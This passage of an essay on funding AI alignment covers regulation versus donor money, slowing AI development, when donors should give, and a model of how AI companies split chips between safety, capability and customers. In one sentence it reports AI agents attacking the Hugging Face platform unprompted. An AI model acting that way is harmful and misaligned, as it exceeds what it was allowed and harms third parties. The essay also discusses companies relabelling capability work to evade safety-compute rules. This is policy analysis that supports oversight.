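The essay uses the model to compare regulation with money. If regulation doubled the time available, the number of trained researchers might double too, because more newcomers would finish learning. Progress would then be 2.8 times as great. To match that with money alone, the field would need eight times as many researchers, which the essay equates with raising yearly spending from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026 already amount to much of that sum, though they also pay for security and field-building.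 But if pay has to rise, eight times the money won't be enough to hire eight times as many researchers. On the assumption in the table, hiring that many would take 64 times the money, or $12.8 billion a year.

### Buying time by slowing AI development

An extra year is therefore very valuable when few years remain, and some people conclude that slowing AI development would do more than any likely increase in research spending. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He changed his mind about slowing down partly because AI now helps build its own successors. He also cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face unprompted.

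Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic has committed to letting such evaluators in. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it has also postponed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. It will try waiting 14 days after training its most advanced models before using them to improve their successors. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

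These measures would gain much less than a year. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The right-hand column below converts them into numbers of researchers, assuming that the field otherwise has two years and that k is 0.5.

| Measure | Median delay | Increase in researchers that would achieve as much |
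|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days | under 1% |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 4% |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months | 17% |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 1–2 years | 125–300% |

The six-week postponement achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. That row gives the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, while the figures for the two waiting periods give the delay in the full automation of AI research. Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, and thinks the figure of two or three days is slightly too low. But even if the 60- to 90-day wait caused three times the delay he expects, that would be only half a year.

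Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough, because he thinks the world needs many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, much longer than the United States' lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he wants AI's benefits, including cures for diseases.

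A slowdown is also hard to get. The essay on funding and regulation guesses that doubling the time available could mean a ten-year delay and cost the big technology companies $5 trillion. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but that President Trump refused and President Xi called it a "Cold War playbook". Congress has since become more favourable. Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto, however, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives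 would have to join them.

Donors can't buy a slowdown, but they can fund campaigns to make one more likely. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year and has two years left. If another $200 million over those two years brought in 10 percent more researchers, it would add about as much progress as the field now makes in a tenth of a year. To be equally useful for alignment, a $200 million campaign would have to raise the chance of a one-year slowdown by ten percentage points. If higher pay halved the effect of the research money, five points would be enough. There's no good evidence on whether $200 million of campaigning can change the odds by that much.

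### Time needs people to use it

Slowing AI development helps alignment only if someone does the research. Amodei writes that in 2023 the question was always what people would do with the extra time, and he thinks there was no good answer. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, lists his current answers, including better alignment, more study of what happens inside models, more testing, and "operational excellence". According to Mynavi News, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train or run its models, and is moving more than 100 others.

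How much time the field needs depends on what is still missing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks it would notice if it couldn't. A few months of better engineering could remove much of the danger if most of it comes from carelessness. But if nobody yet knows how to align a system more capable than people, careful engineering won't be enough, and the field will need as long as the science takes.

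Time and funding also make each other more valuable. In the model, adding 10 percent more researchers produces about 0.1 years of extra progress when the field has two years, and 0.2 when it has four. If campaigners win a slowdown, donors therefore have a reason to spend more on research. Donors would also have to fund it for longer, and two more years at $1 billion a year would cost another $2 billion.

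The timing of a slowdown also matters, because a slowdown postpones the capable models that some experiments need. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so a year spent studying them should teach researchers far more than a year spent on the models of 2023. Regulation may also slow AI more in its early stages than near the end, according to the essay on funding and regulation. The field would then gain most of its extra time when research was least productive.

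### Giving before the windfall

Donors can also choose when to spend. In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, argued that people who expected Anthropic's staff to donate large sums should give before that money arrived. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* summarises his reasoning that a dollar does more for a charity if it arrives before a large increase in the charity's funding. Suppose other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would increase its income by 10 percent this year but only 1 percent next year. If returns are logarithmic, the earlier gift does about ten times as much good.

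Many of Anthropic's staff still can't give away most of their shares, so other donors can act first. But those donors have less to gain than Kaufman's argument suggests, because large funders expected the windfall too. Coefficient Giving roughly tripled its commitments this year, partly to prepare for it. Under logarithmic returns, if yearly commitments were going to jump from $351 million to $3 billion, a dollar given before the jump would be worth more than eight times as much as one given after. If the jump starts from $1 billion instead, the earlier dollar is worth three times as much.

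Early money also gives organisations time to grow. 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy because grantmakers are so scarce. Donors who wait for the windfall could face long delays, and paying now to train grantmakers and mentors could shorten them.

Some research has to be done in sequence, which is another reason to start early. If each project takes a year and builds on the last one's result, a grant at the start of 2027 allows three projects by the end of 2029. A grant at the start of 2029 allows only one, however large it is.

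### What a donor gains by waiting

The main reason to wait is that AI labour is becoming cheaper and better. In a February 2025 interview (Schneider, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*), Amodei estimated that the cost of a model of a given quality was falling roughly fourfold a year. If usage fees fell equally fast, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $60,000 in two years. That is a big assumption, because Amodei was talking mainly about the cost of producing models, and his estimate is almost two years old. Customers may also prefer to pay for the newest models rather than use older ones more cheaply.

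Better projects may also appear. In two years, donors will know whether Resolution hired the people it wanted, and they will know more about which alignment problems AI systems can work on. Donors usually can't redirect money they have already granted, so holding some back lets them fund whatever has turned out best by then.

But waiting is dangerous if AI is developing quickly. Zvi reported in *AI #194* in November that many people had shortened their forecasts, and that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2027. Zvi thought some of them had overreacted. He advised readers to prepare for upheaval in 2027, but also for the possibility that life would still look mostly normal in 2029.

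### A dollar now and a dollar in two years

A rough calculation can combine these considerations for a donor who could either give a dollar now or invest it and give the proceeds in two years. The assumptions below are illustrative, and each gives a factor by which to multiply the value of the later gift.

| What happens over the two years | Effect on the later gift |
|---|---|
| The investment grows by 5% a year after inflation | × 1.10 |
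| There is a 20% chance that the money comes too late to help | × 0.80 |
| The field's yearly spending rises from $1 billion to $3 billion, and the marginal return falls as 1/√S | × 0.58 |
| A quarter of research budgets goes on AI labour, which becomes 16 times cheaper | × 1.31 |

Multiplied together, these give 0.67. Waiting therefore turns a dollar into the equivalent of 67 cents given now, and the donor should give immediately. Other plausible assumptions lead to different answers:

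| Assumption changed | Value of waiting, per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $0.67 |
| The marginal return falls as 1/S | $0.38 |
| There is a 50% chance that the money comes too late | $0.42 |
| The field's spending stays at $1 billion | $1.15 |
| AI labour takes 90% of research budgets | $3.26 |

Cheaper AI labour has the largest effect, but only if it can replace most of the other costs. If AI labour is a quarter of the budget, making it free would cut the cost of research by only 25 percent. Waiting is the better choice once AI labour makes up slightly more than half of the budget. A donor who expects AI to do nearly all alignment research in two years should probably also expect dangerous AI to be closer. Even with a 50 percent chance of being too late, waiting is worth $2.04 if AI labour makes up 90 percent of the budget.

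The calculation leaves out the benefits of calendar time and serial work, so it underrates early grants for building organisations or starting long research programmes. It is more accurate for grants to run AI systems, because a group could spend that money within weeks. A donor could therefore reasonably pay for mentors and new organisations now and keep some money for AI labour later.

### When the money is in AI shares

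The comparison assumes a steady investment, but much of the expected money is in shares of AI companies. Transformer valued the pledges of Anthropic's co-founders at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation in February 2026. The pledges were worth about three times as much when Anthropic listed in November.

Such a fortune could shrink just as quickly. Stan says Nan Ransohoff's projection of $37 billion a year in new giving assumes that donors pay out 10 percent of the roughly $370 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation and by Anthropic's founders and staff. If those assets lost 80 percent of their value, the same payout rate would provide only $7.4 billion a year for all causes combined. Ransohoff notes that the yearly figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out a larger share.

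Chen, who raised the possibility of an 80 percent fall, suspects that Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, is heavily exposed to AI too. One commenter suggested that a crash might be fine for safety, because funding may matter less if AI has stalled. But Stan argues that a crash would cut the budget for outside scrutiny of AI companies just when the case for scrutiny grew stronger. The commenter's view is more convincing if the crash happens because AI stops improving. If share prices fall for some other reason, such as competition that destroys profits, the models could remain just as dangerous while the money to study them disappeared.

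A donor can reduce this risk without giving everything away at once by selling AI shares and investing the proceeds more widely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an 80 percent crash in AI shares, which would also keep the field's spending at $1 billion because other donors would lose money too. Under the original assumptions, a dollar left in AI shares would then be worth 62 cents, and a dollar invested elsewhere would be worth 71 cents. The diversified donor does better mainly because they could still give when few others can. One of Chen's commenters says some of Anthropic's staff expect an AI crash would drag down the whole economy, which would shrink that advantage.

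AI shares may still be the better investment for a donor who is optimistic about the companies. To make up for the risk of a crash in this example, the shares would have to return about 15 percent more than other investments over the two years. They would also tend to be worth most if AI advanced quickly, when alignment funding might be most urgent. Many of Anthropic's staff can't sell most of their shares yet, so for now their donations depend on the share price.

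## Who gives up computing power for safety research inside AI companies

A safety team at a frontier company competes with other teams for chips, and a larger budget for the team doesn't create more of them. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared resource, and its customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if its safety researchers are to get twice as many chips next month, other researchers or customers must get fewer.

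Those chips can earn far more than they cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and took in $16.3 billion, almost $7 for every dollar spent. A donor who paid for a safety team's computing at cost would replace only about a seventh of the revenue that the same computing brings in, on average, when used to serve customers. But serving customers made up at most 27 percent of Anthropic's computing bill. At least 66 percent went on training, research and internal use, so Anthropic presumably expects that work to be worth more than the sales it gives up.

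Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, but gave no figure for such research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic published a partial figure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that about 6 percent of the computing used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. For research carried out by AI systems, the share was 12 percent.

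These percentages allow a rough estimate in dollars. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If all of that counted as AI research and the July week was typical, about $360 million of computing went to safety in six months. That would be large compared with the roughly $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. But some internal use isn't research, and safety covers more than alignment. Anthropic also warns that computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people (Business Today, *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*). Companies have no common method for producing such figures, so nobody can yet rank the companies.

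### Promises of a fixed share

OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. A new "superalignment" team was to do the work. Fortune (2024), citing about six people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise. The company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

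The promise was also vague. Quartz reported that, according to one of Fortune's sources, OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. In either case, the promise covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's computing doubled every year after that, the company could have kept its promise while giving alignment only 2.5 percent of its total computing in the fourth year under the first reading, or 0.6 percent under the second.

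Other proposals give safety a fixed share of current spending, so that it grows with the company. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites a 2024 article in *Science* by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, who called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic spent $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in six months. A third of that would be about $2 billion, five to six times the estimate above. The comparison is loose, because the proposed third includes salaries and covers ethical use as well as safety.

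AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes legal minimums for the shares of a company's total computing power that go to serving outside customers and to safety research. The minimums might be 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used it for capability research instead, and would rise only if it seemed to be producing progress on safety. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares.

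Under a proposal from IFP, a Washington think tank, the government would define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research to customers and new applications, or to research that makes automation safer. So far, no company is required to make such a shift. Six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to monitoring their models and having auditors assess their controls, but, as Gan points out, it reserves no computing power for safety.

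### A model with three uses for the same chips

Gan's paper compares two ways a company can get more computing power for safety research, which are to take it from customers or from capability research. In his model, capability research starts with 50 percent of the company's computing power, safety research with 5 percent and customers with 45 percent. The total doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task.

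Progress in capability rises with the square root of the computing used for it, so halving the research share slows progress by 29 percent. This delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months, because the company has more chips by the later stages.

Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger. The chance per month of losing control of the AI, if it hasn't happened already, is

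λ = (h + k × pace of capability progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running a model of a given ability for another month, and k is the danger that comes with each gain in ability. Both depend on the model's current ability. If S rises by 0.69, the danger at every later moment halves.

Gan assumes that half of all safety learning needs no computing of its own, since a company learns from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s. The knowledge added each month is

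0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5%))

Almost tripling safety research's share of computing power, from 5 to 14.8 percent, increases the knowledge gained each month by only 36 percent.

A regulator then chooses the shares that make a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company. Customers may not lose more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months. Extra chips also bring customers diminishing returns, so they reach this limit when their share of the chips falls from 45 to 35.2 percent.

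### Taking chips from customers or from capability research

If the chips come from those used to serve customers, capability research keeps its 50 percent and every new capability still arrives on the same date. The only loss is in service to customers.

Each percentage point of computing power taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. This gives researchers more time to learn before each dangerous capability arrives, but the company also spends longer running models at each level of danger. In Gan's baseline the extra learning matters more, so a point taken from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

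The delay also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need when the period ends. If customers can use all of those chips immediately, their share jumps to 95 percent at that point. Each month of delay then harms them a lot, and taking the safety computing from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research. If they can use no more than 45 percent, perhaps because chips set up for training suit them badly, delay does little harm, and it is better to take the computing from capability research. The two options do equal harm if customers can use 63.5 percent.

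Whether safety research should take computing power from capability research or from customers also depends on how much capability research already gets. Losing one percentage point slows capability research less when it has 70 percent of the computing power than when it has 50 percent. Gan finds that above 64 percent, the computing power should come from capability research, however much customers can use. He argues that Anthropic is probably past that level, because at least 73 percent of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. But free access to Claude may account for 7 points of that. If 6 percent of the remaining 66 points went to safety, about 62 percent would be left for capability research and internal use combined, which is below Gan's threshold. Anthropic's accounts therefore don't show which of the two sources the company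 would lose less by using.

How customers value the service matters even more. If the value they get from each extra chip falls more slowly than Gan assumes, customers should give up chips for safety research even when they can't use the ones that capability research would release. If that value falls much faster, the chips should come from capability research in every case.

### What the main results depend on

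In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if nothing changes. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research until safety has 14.8 percent, and keeping it there, lowers the chance to 58 percent. Imposing the same total loss on customers early on lowers it to 51 percent. The company then starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and returns to 5 percent about halfway through the capability gains. Acting early works better because the knowledge gained protects at every later stage, and customers lose less at the start, when AI models are weaker and there are fewer chips. Letting the regulator also slow capability research would lower the chance by less than one more percentage point.

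The early plan reduces a starting chance of 25 percent to 14 percent, and a starting chance of 10 percent to about 5 percent. The chance falls by roughly half in both cases because the assumed productivity of safety research is the same.

The model's figures for the danger and for the productivity of safety research rest on an example and a guess, not on measurements. The AI Futures Project offered the 75 percent danger figure "for the sake of example" and guessed that strict risk limits could lower it to 40 percent. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and works backwards to how much a month of safety research must achieve. The model's estimate of what safety research can do is therefore derived from a guess about regulation.

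The early plan also needs a safety team that can immediately use about seven times as many chips. Gan's model doesn't limit how quickly researchers can learn to use them. AI agents could use some of the extra computing power, but mainly on problems where there is already a reliable way to score results.

Gan discloses that Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the code under his direction. His published equations reproduce the 58 percent, but the result depends heavily on how much extra computing is assumed to add to safety knowledge. The rows below vary that assumption. In every row, full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers give up the same share of chips to raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent.

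| Share of safety learning that depends on computing | Extra knowledge gained each month | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72% | 42% |
| Half (Gan's assumption) | 36% | 58% |
| A quarter | 18% | 66% |
| A tenth | 7% | 72% |
| None | 0% | 75% |

Whether moving chips to safety research would be an efficient use of them depends mostly on which row is closest to the truth. Alignment researchers inside companies reportedly benefit a great deal from plentiful computing power, which suggests one of the upper rows. If the main shortage is good ideas or people to judge results, one of the lower rows is more likely, and customers would give up a fifth of their chips for very little benefit.

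Gan may also be too pessimistic in one respect. In his baseline, safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power rather than the amount, so 5 percent of the chips yields no more knowledge at the end of the 18 months than at the start, even though the company then has eight times as many chips. If learning from computing instead rises with the square root of the amount, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 59 percent, and a safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it to 35 percent. But if safety research is only a quarter as productive as he assumes and the underlying danger is the same, the larger share lowers the chance only from 98 to 97 percent.

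### Relabelling capability research as safety research

A required share also needs a definition of safety research that companies can't stretch to cover other work. Much of their work improves safety and capability together, as training on human judgements did. When Anthropic calculated its 6 percent figure, it counted work as capability work if it advanced both equally. It also relied on rough labels, because it doesn't normally plan its computing by individual workload.

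Suppose 6 percent of another company's research computing is clearly for safety, 14 percent helps safety and capability equally, and 80 percent is purely for capability. The company would report 6 percent under Anthropic's method, but it could report 20 percent for the same use of computing if it counted the mixed work as safety.

A rule could even do harm if companies relabel capability research as safety research. Suppose a regulator orders a company to move 9.8 percentage points of its computing power from customers to safety, and the company uses all of it for capability research instead. Customers lose as much computing power as they would if the company complied, but dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. In Gan's equations, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 77 percent. It would fall to about 67 percent if half of the work were genuine safety research, and to 58 percent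 if all of it were.

Honest safety research that also advances capability does much less damage in the model. If a chip used for safety speeds up capability a fifth as much as a chip used for capability research, Gan finds that the chance of catastrophe rises by less than one percentage point. The AI Futures Project makes a similar assumption when it treats its 25 percent safety minimum as equivalent to another 5 percent for capability. Even if a safety chip advanced capability as much as a capability chip, Gan's equations would still give about a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, because the company would also gain safety knowledge. An auditor should therefore worry most about work that teaches nothing about safety, and less about useful safety work that also improves the product. That advice fails if extra computing produces hardly any safety knowledge, because its main effect would then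 be faster progress in capability.

The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could tell safety research from capability research, since the companies know far more about the work and most of it mixes the two. It would instead require companies to publish the results and code from everything they do with the computing power set aside for safety, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this computing power for capability research would bear the whole cost and give the benefits to its competitors.

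A company that must reveal its code when it publishes safety research may keep its best models and methods out of the experiments. The results might then be of little use for understanding the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more, as long as any capability advances were still published. It also considers keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much the company gains from it.

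Companies could get around the customer share as well. A friendly outside firm could buy access to a model, use it to generate training data, and send the data back. The chips would count as serving a customer while helping to build the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' data.

It would also let companies meet the safety minimum by donating computing power to outside nonprofits, which have less reason to disguise product development as safety research. A quarter of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026 cost about $2.2 billion, or roughly $4.5 billion at a yearly rate. One rough guess from 2025 is that researchers outside the companies could usefully spend $100 million a year on computing, about 2 percent of that amount. Unless they can use far more, companies would have to keep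 nearly all of a 25 percent share in-house, where disguised product work is hardest to detect.
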